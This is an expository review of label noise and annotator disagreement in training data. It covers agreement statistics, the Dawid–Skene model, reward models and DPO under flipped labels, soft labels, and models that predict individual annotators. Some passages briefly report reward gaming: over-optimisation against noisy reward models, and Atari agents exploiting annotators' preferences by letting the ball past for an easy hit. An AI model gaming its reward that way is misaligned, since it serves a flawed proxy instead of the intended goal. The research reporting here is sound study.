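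Careless work is also a problem. Some of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had seen annotators make mistakes because they were tired, or judge the sentiment of a text by its keywords without reading it carefully. Two had struggled to stop crowdworkers from using language models. The founder of the company in Sofia, however, said that problems came less from laziness than from misunderstanding what a task required. When annotators' labels were inconsistent, the company brought them into the office to agree on an interpretation.

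It is hard to catch careless annotators without also removing those who disagree for good reasons. Fleisig and colleagues cite an interview study in which practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from labels that ignored the instructions. They suggest control items with an obvious answer, like the easy pairs in *HREF*'s entry test. A project could withhold pay when annotators fail these items and still pay in full for disputed ones. Annotators would then have less reason to guess what a reviewer thinks, though they might still do so in the hope of promotion.

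Clients also have a right to decide what their products should recognise. If a carmaker needs dry grass separated from gravel, the distinction isn't wrong just because an annotator thinks it is pointless. Labelling companies also don't have to let annotators vote on definitions, such as whether an SUV counts as a car.

However, a client with the right to define a category can still be wrong about which items belong in it. The client in Sofia could decide that its software needed a category for people over 65, but that didn't make it possible to tell from a photograph whether someone was 64 or 66. A client that adds a rule later also has no good reason to treat earlier labels as mistakes. If the annotator's account of the dry grass is accurate, the client changed the task after the team had finished it, and the annotators had to do the extra work.

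### Agreement for the sake of publication

Academic researchers often design their own labelling tasks and know what the data are for, but they feel pressure to make annotators agree. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in November and December 2025. All had labelled data, and nine had managed annotation projects, in fields such as education and law.

Seven of the ten managers measured agreement between annotators. Four managers, including three of those seven, said that high agreement does not necessarily mean that labels are correct. Most of the managers still tried to reach high agreement, because they thought outsiders would not otherwise accept their data as valid. One described a gap between what is publishable and what researchers should be doing.

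Trying to raise agreement can change what a project measures. One interviewee had worked on a study of gender stereotypes in criminal trials, in which annotators labelled transcript passages that used stereotypes, such as portraying a woman as hypersexual. People in court often interrupt each other, so the annotators were unsure whether to label a broken-up exchange once or three times. The team decided to label longer passages, which it expected to raise agreement. But a claim that a lawyer repeated several times in one passage now counted only once. The interviewee thought this was a real loss, because hearing a claim five times influences people more than hearing it once.

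Eight of the ten researchers also read through a sample of labels to see whether they looked right, an informal check that some called a "sniff test". They generally did not record or publish the results. Very few had asked annotators to label the same items again later. One seemed surprised by the idea: "I don't know that that's ever been done."

Three of the interviewees believed that some of their items were ambiguous, but the next stage of their work still required a single gold label for each one.

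## How much label noise a trained model withstands

If annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, estimating how many labels are wrong takes some algebra and some assumptions about how annotators make mistakes. The agreement rate does not show whether that many wrong labels would harm a model, so researchers measure the harm by corrupting labels on purpose and training models on them.

### From an agreement rate to an error rate

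Suppose that every pair of replies has one correct preference label, and that each annotator independently records the opposite one with probability $e$, the flip rate. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.16$$

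The equation has another solution, 0.84, because two people who are usually wrong agree as often as two people who are usually right.

The 73% agreement rate is consistent with different values of the annotator's flip rate $e$, depending on how often the reviewer is wrong. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, every disagreement is the annotator's mistake and $e$ is 0.27. If the reviewer is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the annotator, $e$ is about 0.21.

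A majority vote of three is wrong when at least two of the three annotators are wrong, which happens with probability $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$. Voting cuts a flip rate of 0.16 to 0.07 and one of 0.27 to 0.18. But the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair. The table compares that case with two others that produce the same agreement rate.

| | Independent mistakes on all pairs | Independent mistakes on the harder 60% of pairs only | Independent mistakes on all pairs, plus a shared misreading of 10% |
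|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Wrong labels from one annotator | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| Wrong labels after a vote of three | 7% | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong labels after a vote of very many | 0% | 0% | 10% |

In the middle case, annotators get the easy pairs right and make mistakes on 34% of the harder ones, where a vote of three helps much less. In the last case, the guidelines lead everyone to reverse the intended preference on a tenth of the pairs, and those labels stay wrong however many people vote. A project can't tell from the agreement rate which case it is in, so 16% is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

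### Estimating how each annotator errs

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's pattern of mistakes, even when nobody knows the true labels. Annotator $i$ has a table of probabilities $\pi^{(i)}_{kl}$, the chance of giving label $l$ to an item whose true label is $k$. If $p_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $y_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s label for item $j$, then

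$$P(\text{item } j \text{ is } k) \;\propto\; p_k \prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

The calculation usually starts by using the majority labels to work out each annotator's table. It then uses the tables to update each item's probable label, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose 20% of chatbot replies are unsafe. Two lenient annotators each miss half of the unsafe replies and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. A third catches 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. If the two lenient annotators call a reply safe and the third calls it unsafe, a majority vote labels it safe. The Dawid–Skene model gives the reply a 76% chance of being unsafe, by comparing $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.045$ for "unsafe" with $0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.014$ for "safe".

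The standard model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. If nearly all of them misread the guidelines in the same way, the model will estimate the wrong labels as true and rate the one person who understood the task as unreliable. The model also requires several labels per item, but InstructGPT's developers usually collected one.

Projects that collect preference labels usually shuffle which reply appears as A, so a table of mistakes for "A" and "B" can only show a habit of choosing by position. To find out whether an annotator favours longer replies, the project must first recode the labels as "longer" and "shorter".

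### Random and patterned mistakes

The effect of label noise on a model also depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated a project in which they knew every true label. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and corrupted the labels as a careless or biased annotator might. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, which are all a real project would have, and once against the true ones. They repeated this for 200 amounts of corruption, with kappas from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label.

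When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. The mistakes had no pattern to learn, so the network's correct predictions were counted as errors wherever a test label was wrong. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so at low kappas the network's measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. This overestimate occurred below a kappa of about 0.55 when the relationship between feature and label was very strong, at values researchers commonly tolerate when it was moderate or strong, and could occur even above 0.8 when it was weak.

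The simulation's main finding is that patterned mistakes make a model look better than it is, though they don't necessarily make it worse. This still rules out a safe threshold for agreement, because a project with a kappa of 0.8 could have a misleading test score and no sign of it.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the items on which two annotators disagree by testing whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. If one annotator often marks rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, the same combination of labels will recur. This test can't work for a choice between two replies, because when two annotators disagree and one chose A, the other must have chosen B. A project with preference labels could instead check whether one annotator usually chose the longer or more cautious reply in disputed pairs.

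### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Many researchers have claimed that a model cannot agree with annotators more often than annotators agree with each other. With independent mistakes, it is easy to show that this is false. A model that is right with probability $a$ agrees with an annotator at a rate of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The model agrees with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other whenever it makes fewer mistakes than a single annotator ($a > 1 - e$). A model can do that because random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of labels. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, a perfect model would match each of them 84% of the time. Mistakes in the test labels therefore limit its measured accuracy to 84%.

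Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested whether a model can agree with its annotators more than they agree with each other. They ran simulations in which two annotators each labelled half of the training data. In the simplest version, the annotators' F1 score against each other was 0.58, and the model's average score against them was 0.67. The researchers then gave the annotators different thresholds, made them more or less consistent, and hid from the model some of the information the annotators used. The model's score was higher than the annotators' in 46 of 54 combinations of these settings. In all eight exceptions the model lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven of them it also picked its answers partly at random.

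Real systems have also outperformed the agreement between annotators. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 such systems. They also describe a drawback of treating human agreement as a ceiling on performance. The creators of one word-similarity dataset collected new labels because models had already reached human agreement on the older datasets, which might still have been useful.

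But a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other and still be wrong. In the simulations, the model's advantage grew as the annotators' thresholds moved apart, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. If a strict reviewer and a lenient annotator each label half of a safety dataset, a model could agree with both of them unusually well without following the reviewer's policy or anyone else's.

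### Reward models under random flips

In most experiments on preference data, researchers add noise by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random share $p$ of pairs. If a share $s$ of the labels favoured reply A before the swaps, the new share is $s(1-p) + (1-s)p$. With $s = 0.90$ and $p = 0.20$, it falls to 0.74. A reward model should still score A higher, but the best-fitting gap between the scores drops from $\ln(90/10) = 2.20$ to $\ln(74/26) = 1.05$. With enough data, randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels weakens every preference without reversing any.

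Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. On one dataset the model had been overconfident, so this shift reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 0.183 to 0.086.

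The figure of 79% of best accuracy overstates how well a model withstood the noise, because guessing scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave an accuracy of about 55%, a loss of three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Keeping 95%, the top of the range, would mean losing less than a fifth of that advantage. However, the datasets already contained some wrong labels, so the models may have tolerated more noise than the experiment added. If 20% of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would make 38% wrong.

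More recent results also show that reward models can withstand label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, which was competitive with training on the original labels. Training on entirely random labels gave 0.532. Scores fell least on safety comparisons and more on difficult chat questions and reasoning, so an average score can hide larger losses in the areas annotators find hardest.

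### Chatbots under random flips

The final chatbot is more sensitive to label noise. Gao and colleagues trained small language models to summarise posts and hold conversations, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used a larger reward model both to generate the "correct" preferences and to measure the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's reply beat the starting model's.

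When fewer than 30% of the labels were flipped, flipping another 10% of them lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%.

The shape of this curve has a plausible statistical explanation. Random flips shrink the average lean towards the better reply by a factor of $1-2p$, but the chance variation in the labels stays about the same. To detect the lean as reliably as before, a project needs roughly

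$$\frac{1}{(1-2p)^2}$$

times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Gao and colleagues did not collect more pairs as the noise increased, so the useful information ran out quickly at the end.

The same formula helps in deciding whether to label more pairs or to label each pair several times. At 73% agreement, $(1-2e)^2$ is 0.46, so each label is worth a little under half of a perfect one. A budget of 30,000 labels could provide single labels for 30,000 pairs, worth about 14,000 perfect labels, or three votes on each of 10,000 pairs, worth about 7,400. If mistakes are random and new pairs are cheap, single labels are the better choice, but they don't show where annotators disagree.

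*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how label noise can harm a chatbot even when the reward model seems to work. The researchers used language models to imitate human annotators, flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels, and trained reward models on the result. A chatbot then wrote $n$ replies to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. With few labels flipped, the win rate kept rising as $n$ increased. With 25% flipped, it rose at first and then fell, which is known as over-optimisation. No lower rate tested had this effect.

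Over-optimisation happens because a reply's score reflects both its quality and the reward model's error. The highest-scoring of four replies probably scores well because it is good, but the highest-scoring of a thousand is more likely to owe its score to an error in the reward model. Training the reward model on noisy labels makes these errors larger.

Reward models trained on real human preferences showed the same rise and fall. When Dubois and colleagues tested the parts of their simulation separately, the flips accounted for most of the effect. Using thirteen different simulated annotators without flips did not produce it. Human judges also compared an older OpenAI model with chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. The chatbot trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, about the same as before training (44%), and one trained on labels from a single consistent simulated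 annotator won 50%. However, the noisy simulated labels contained more noise than human labels, and a chatbot trained on human labels won 55%.

These results explain much of the apparent conflict over how robust preference training is. Accuracy only measures whether the reward model ranks two ordinary replies correctly. Training a chatbot is a search for replies with very high scores, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that this search amplifies the reward model's errors. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports both accuracy and win rate for two versions of the same method. As label noise increased, the win rates of both versions fell, but test accuracy rose slightly in one and fell marginally in the other, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the damage.

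The losses can be large at realistic noise levels. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests Mistral-7B, an open language model, trained with a method related to DPO. Preference training raised the model's win rate, adjusted for reply length, from 17.1% to 32.1%. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered the trained model's win rate to 25.1%, which removed almost half of the gain.

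When models train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, label noise means wrong answers in the answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of this noise. Wrong answers in 20–30% of the data measurably reduced performance, and the models' reasoning became shorter. With half of the answers wrong, every improved training algorithm tested still did worse than the ordinary algorithm did on clean data.

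### Sensitivity depends on the task

Some tasks tolerate very little label noise. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games from comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. Human annotators made mistakes on 5–10% of the comparisons. When the researchers simulated mistakes at these rates, the agents' performance hardly dropped in most games but dropped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

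An annotator error rate that is harmless when every pair of clips is informative can produce more false preferences than correct ones when few pairs are. In Montezuma's Revenge the player rarely scores, so most pairs contain no points and should be labelled equal. Suppose that only 40 of 1,000 pairs include a score, and that the annotator makes a mistake on 10% of all pairs. The reward model gets 36 correct preferences from the informative pairs. If each mistake on the other 960 pairs records a preference, it also gets 96 false ones from those.

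This could also affect chatbot developers. A rare but dangerous mistake, such as omitting a warning about a drug interaction, may determine the correct label in very few pairs, so the overall flip rate is a poor measure of how well the labels train the model to avoid it.

### Flips that follow a pattern

The noise in Gao's experiments was unbiased, meaning that it did not favour a particular kind of reply. One version flipped labels uniformly at random, and the other two made mistakes more likely when the replies were close in quality. All three did similar harm at the same rate, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters more than the type. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality, however, helped against mistakes on close pairs, even though it discarded over half of the data, but did nothing against uniform flips.

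Cho and colleagues compared random label flips with flips chosen by length, which taught the model that shorter replies are better. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and the preference dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO built to withstand noise. GAPO, the researchers' own method, gives less weight to preferences that look fragile.

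| Method | Kind of flip | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO | By length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | Random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO | By length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

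With ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random, a difference of over five points. Small differences in the table are probably due to chance, since DPO did slightly better at 20% than at 10% with both kinds of flip. Dr. DPO handled random flips well but fell below 50% when 20% of the labels were flipped by length, so a method that works against random noise can fail against the kind that people produce.

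The effect of label noise depends heavily on which labels are flipped. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the longer reply in 62% of pairs. Flipping a random 10% of the labels would lower that figure to about 60%, but flipping the same number only where the longer reply had won would lower it to 52% and nearly erase the preference. Flipping 20% would lower it to 57% if the flips were random and to 42% if they were targeted, in which case the model would learn to prefer shorter replies.

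Systematic errors are dangerous when they depend on what the replies contain, but other systematic errors are less harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in how annotators used a rating scale, and scores hardly changed. An annotator who is equally harsh about everything can still put replies in the right order.

Wrong labels are also hard to find afterwards. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random, the fifth of pairs to which GAPO gave the least weight contained only 30% flipped labels.

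### Why random flips are a poor stand-in for people

Researchers still use random label flips to represent human disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls them a standard protocol and uses them to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips are easy to add and make methods easy to compare, but they resemble only careless annotations, not subjective or contradictory ones. Zhang and colleagues linked about 40% of the contested preferences they read to length, which a model can learn to recognise.

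Some newer work assumes that label noise depends more closely on the content being labelled. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the probability of a flipped label depend on the prompt and the two replies, and trains a separate part of the model to estimate that probability. This is more realistic, but it still treats every unexpected label as a corrupted version of one shared human preference.

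In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared people with simulated annotators. A simulated figure had to learn to stand, walk or run from 1,000 comparisons of its movements, collected over ten rounds. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the human label. The simulated annotator always chose the movement with the higher score under a fixed formula.

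After the first round, when the movements were still mostly random, the human labels produced better results than the simulated labels on all three tasks, but by the last round they produced worse ones. The figure that had learned to stand from human labels then averaged 61% of the performance of one trained on the formula itself, compared with 96% for simulated labels. For walking, the averages were 80% with human labels and 91% with simulated ones.

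With 50 votes per pair, careless mistakes should almost disappear. The remaining difference probably came from pairs that people could not tell apart, or from a shared idea of good standing that differed from the formula. A constant flip rate would not account for either cause or for the change over time. Metcalf and colleagues found that training only on pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully help, as one would expect if the crowd's errors were shared.

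Annotators can also want something other than what the task rewards. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, annotators of Montezuma's Revenge penalised the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit at the restart. The researchers treated this as a separate problem from mislabelling, and even perfectly careful annotators would not have prevented it.

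Other researchers count such differences as noise. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases in one robotics dataset and 55% in another, and describes the annotations as exceptionally noisy. Random choices would contradict the reward only about half the time. A rate of 60% over many labels therefore suggests that the annotators judged by a standard that partly opposed the reward function, in which case reversing every label would have brought the data closer to it. The paper tested the effect of noise by flipping labels at random in a different set of tasks. This can show how a model is affected when labels become less informative, but not when they consistently follow a different standard.

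The same caution applies to estimates for chatbot data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, close to the 37% of items on which Anthropic's researchers and annotators disagreed. If the noisy labels were random flips, the dataset would be near the steep part of Gao's curve, where a few more wrong labels make the trained model much worse. But neither the curve nor the advice to collect more labels applies if many of them reflect annotators' own ideas of what "helpful" means.

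In 2008, Reidsma and Carletta recommended a better test, which is to simulate the kind and amount of disagreement that a project suspects in its own data. For the health chatbot, the client could relabel a few hundred random pairs and compare its choices with the annotators'. If they differ mostly on pairs where the annotators preferred the more detailed reply, the team could add more labels of that kind to the training data, retrain the chatbot, and count how often it leaves out a safety warning.

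## What happens when models are trained on real disagreement

The experiments with flipped labels started with one label per item and corrupted it. When annotators disagree, a project instead has several conflicting labels for an item. It can use the most popular label, discard the item, ask an expert, or train on all the conflicting labels. Researchers have compared these methods on the same data, and which one works best often depends on how they score the models.

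### Five votes and the targets they produce

Suppose three of five annotators call a chatbot's reply about medication unsafe and the other two call it safe. The model learns something different depending on how the training method handles this disagreement.

| Method | Training target for this reply |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Unsafe", with probability 1 |
| Dropping contested items | None, because the model never sees the reply |
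| Expert adjudication | The expert's label, with probability 1 |
| Soft label | "Unsafe" 0.6, "safe" 0.4 |
| Predicting each annotator | "Unsafe" for three named annotators, "safe" for the other two |

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the target a low probability. If $q_c$ is the target's share for label $c$ and $p_c$ is the model's probability for it, the loss is

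$$L = -\sum_c q_c \ln p_c$$

Let $p$ be the model's probability for "unsafe". With the majority label, the loss is $-\ln p$, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. With the soft label, it is

$$L = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. If the model raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9, the majority loss drops from 0.51 to 0.11, but the soft-label loss rises from 0.67 to 0.98. With preference labels, a 3–2 vote likewise sets a finite gap between the two replies' reward scores, whereas a majority label pushes the gap up for as long as training continues.

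*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, minimises KL divergence, which equals the cross-entropy minus a constant that depends only on the votes, so it favours the same predictions. A project can also include the reply in the training data five times, once with each annotator's label. The average loss over the five copies equals the soft-label loss, but items with more labels count for more in training.

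Majority votes also exaggerate how much people agree. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a given kind of reply unsafe, a majority of five annotators will call it unsafe about 68% of the time, and a majority of 51 about 93% of the time. A model trained on many such votes will learn to predict "unsafe" with those probabilities instead of 60%.

A project can predict each annotator's labels by training a separate model for every person, or one model with a separate output for each. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes both, and also groups similar annotators to give each model more labels. The amount of data per person limits these methods. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, for example, has outputs for only the 106 annotators who labelled at least 50 training posts.

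*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the spread of annotators' votes is the correct training target and should not be treated as a noisy measurement of one true label. This makes sense if the goal is to predict what people would say. But if two of the five annotators misread the client's policy, the soft label trains the model to assign their misreading a 40% probability.

### Images that people find hard to recognise

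Some of the best evidence for soft labels comes from image recognition. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), 2,571 people sorted 10,000 photographs into ten categories, such as cat, dog and ship. The photographs came from CIFAR10, a standard collection, and were only 32 pixels wide, so people often disagreed about what they showed. Each image received about 51 judgements.

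The researchers trained eight kinds of neural network on these images, once with the original single labels and once with the spread of votes. Training on the votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR10 images. On the most unfamiliar test images, which included zebras labeled "horse", it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. These gains are small, but they appeared for every network and every test set. Accuracy counted only whether a network's first choice matched a single correct label, so the measure did not favor networks trained on the votes.

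The networks' confidence changed more than their accuracy. Those trained on votes were much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right. This difference would help a product that passes uncertain cases to a person.

The annotators who gave 51 judgements per image could instead have labelled about half a million new images once each. Peterson and colleagues did not test that alternative, so their result doesn't show that repeated judgements are a good use of annotators' time.

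### How the score can decide the winner

In another experiment, Peterson and colleagues took networks they had already trained on CIFAR10 and trained them further on either the original labels or the votes. The table gives the range of cross-entropy losses (lower is better) for five kinds of network.

| Further training | Scored against people's votes | Scored against the original labels | Scored against single labels for new images |
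|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.46–0.65 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.34–0.59 |
| People's votes | 0.28–0.35 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.33–0.48 |

For all five networks, training on votes gave a better score against votes, and training on the original labels gave a better score against those labels. The last column is the most informative because its labels came from a newer collection of similar images. Training on votes gave a better score in that column for every network, though for one the difference was only 0.01.

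The same experiment confirms that training a model on single labels drawn at random from the votes works as well as training it on soft labels that give the full spread of votes. The results were within 0.01 of each other when scored against people's votes. Using the average votes for a whole category, instead of the votes for each image, worked less well, with losses of 0.36 to 0.44.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest comparison of training methods. It uses six datasets, including Peterson's images, grammatical tags for words in tweets, and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. It scores every model with a hard evaluation, which checks the model's top answer against one gold label, and a soft evaluation, which compares the model's probabilities with the spread of votes.

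The ranking of the methods depended on the dataset and the type of evaluation. Soft labels did best on both types of evaluation when the dataset was large and had many judgements per item from good annotators. Otherwise, training on gold and soft labels together generally gave the best hard scores. Jamison and Gurevych had earlier found no advantage for soft labels, but they used only hard scores and compared fewer methods.

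The number of judgements matters partly because a few votes are weak evidence about a wider group. A 3–2 split is compatible with about 23% to 88% of people choosing "unsafe", whereas a 30–20 split narrows the range to 46% to 72%. In a large dataset these errors partly cancel out across similar items, but they have less chance to do so in the smallest of Uma's datasets, which has only 800 items.

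Gold labels can also contradict the annotators. Uma and colleagues show a photograph whose gold label is "street", although every annotator chose "inside city", a reasonable description. A hard evaluation would mark a model wrong for predicting the annotators' unanimous choice.

Many comparisons of training methods are circular because the choice of test labels determines which method scores higher. Suppose the client and the majority of annotators disagree on 15 of 100 test replies. If the test uses the majority's labels, a model that has learned the majority's standard perfectly will score 100%, and one that has learned the client's standard perfectly will score 85%. If the client relabels the test, the two scores swap.

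Soft evaluation has a similar problem, because it rewards a model for reproducing a 3–2 split among annotators even if a confusing sentence in the guidelines caused the split. Comparing training methods fairly requires a standard independent of them, such as the client's own labels for a random sample, the judgements of new users, or a later medical diagnosis.

### Adding annotators to each item

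The number of labels per item can affect testing as well as training. *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (Kadasi and Singh, 2023) used ChaosNLI, a collection of 4,645 language problems with 100 new labels each. In two of its three parts, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kadasi and Singh randomly drew between 1 and 100 labels per item and trained five language models on either the majority label or the spread of votes.

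When models were trained on the spread of votes, the average gap in accuracy between the best and worst numbers of labels per item was about 11 points in one of the sentence-pair parts, 18 in the other, and 3 in the explanations part. (The paper's text gives the first two averages for the wrong parts, as its table of results shows.) In the sentence-pair parts, most models did best with 80 or more labels per item. But RoBERTa, when trained on the spread of votes, did best in one of those parts with only 20, and two models did best on the explanations with three.

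Kadasi and Singh conclude that more labels do not guarantee a better model. The results with three labels are weak evidence for this. They were at most about three points better than the worst results, on a test of about 150 items, and these models learned almost nothing from the explanations data at any number of labels.

The large gains are also difficult to interpret because the researchers drew the test labels in the same way as the training labels. Suppose that, for each item, 70% of people would give the same answer, and a model always predicts that answer. It will match a single person's label 70% of the time, the majority of three people 78% of the time, and the majority of 100 people almost always. Its measured accuracy would rise by nearly 30 points without any change to the model. To measure how much extra training labels help, researchers would have to test every model against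 the same 100-person majority.

### Predicting individual annotators

A model trained only on majority votes can't learn what the outvoted annotators thought. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in three datasets of offensive or hateful posts, a model trained on majority labels was less confident about posts on which annotators had disagreed. The correlation between agreement and confidence was between 0.37 and 0.45. Some automatic cleaning methods treat low confidence as a sign of a wrong label, so they could remove contested posts along with mislabeled ones.

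Anand and colleagues then trained DisCo, a model that takes a post and an annotator's identity and predicts that annotator's label. Overall, it was much less confident about minority labels than about majority ones. But for posts where the first model had given the majority label a probability below 0.5, DisCo was more confident about the minority labels. The researchers conclude that the minority labels contain information that is lost when only the majority label is kept, and suggest that the majority was wrong about some of the posts.

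The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased in its favour. The researchers selected posts for which the first model's output had pointed to a different label. Any model also trained on the minority labels would probably predict them for those posts, whether or not it was given the annotators' identities. The confidence figures also come from the posts used in training, so they don't show that DisCo could predict the same people's labels for new posts.

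DisCo also needs many labels from each person. One of the datasets had 7,912 annotators, who each gave fewer than 20 labels on average. On that dataset, the model learned only one label with confidence for over three-quarters of the posts that annotators disagreed on.

More recent systems do better at predicting individuals, at least when they have information about the annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Learning With Disagreements, a competition in which 15 teams submitted predictions for four text datasets. The 2025 edition dropped the cross-entropy and conventional hard scores used in 2023. One part of the competition compared each system's predicted spread of votes with the real one, and the other checked its predictions for individual annotators.

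For unordered labels, the organisers compared the predicted and real splits using Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a system predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for the medication reply and the real split is 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$. For rating scales, they used a measure that also counts how far apart the ratings are, so if the annotator chose 6, predicting 5 is a smaller mistake than predicting 1.

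The three leading systems predicted each annotator's label and pooled the predictions into a soft label. The winner used a language model and gave it as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit. The runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model ten examples per annotator. Examples of an annotator's labels helped the winning system a great deal, but age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model did improve when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

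How accurately systems predicted individual labels depended heavily on the dataset. In a collection of possibly ironic replies, labelled by 506 people, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. In a dataset of sentence pairs that the same four people labelled throughout, the best system cut the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. But the leading systems also used explanations those four people had written for their labels, and an explanation often reveals the label it justifies.

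Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The competition is therefore good evidence of how well models can predict the judgments of a known team, but not those of a chatbot's future users. The competition also no longer measures ordinary accuracy, so it can't show whether learning from disagreement improves it.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) measures the effect of training on real disagreement in detecting sexist comments in several Arabic dialects. It compares majority labels with soft labels and with predicting each annotator's label. In all 16 comparisons, the difference in macro-F1 was indistinguishable from zero. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models marked more comments as contested than the annotators had, and were only slightly better than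 a simple word-frequency method at telling contested comments from unanimous ones.

The newer results strengthen the case for keeping individual labels when the goal is to know who would disagree. They add little to the older evidence that soft labels make a model's top answer more accurate.

### What specialists' labels add

Expert adjudication is expensive, so a project has to decide where to use it. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used it for a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded images separately on a five-point scale, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

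They did this for only 5,695 images. The researchers used 3,737 of them to tune the model, choosing settings such as input image resolution, and 1,958 for the final test. The model learned from a separate set of 1.6 million images labelled by ordinary graders, so it was not trained directly on the specialists' labels.

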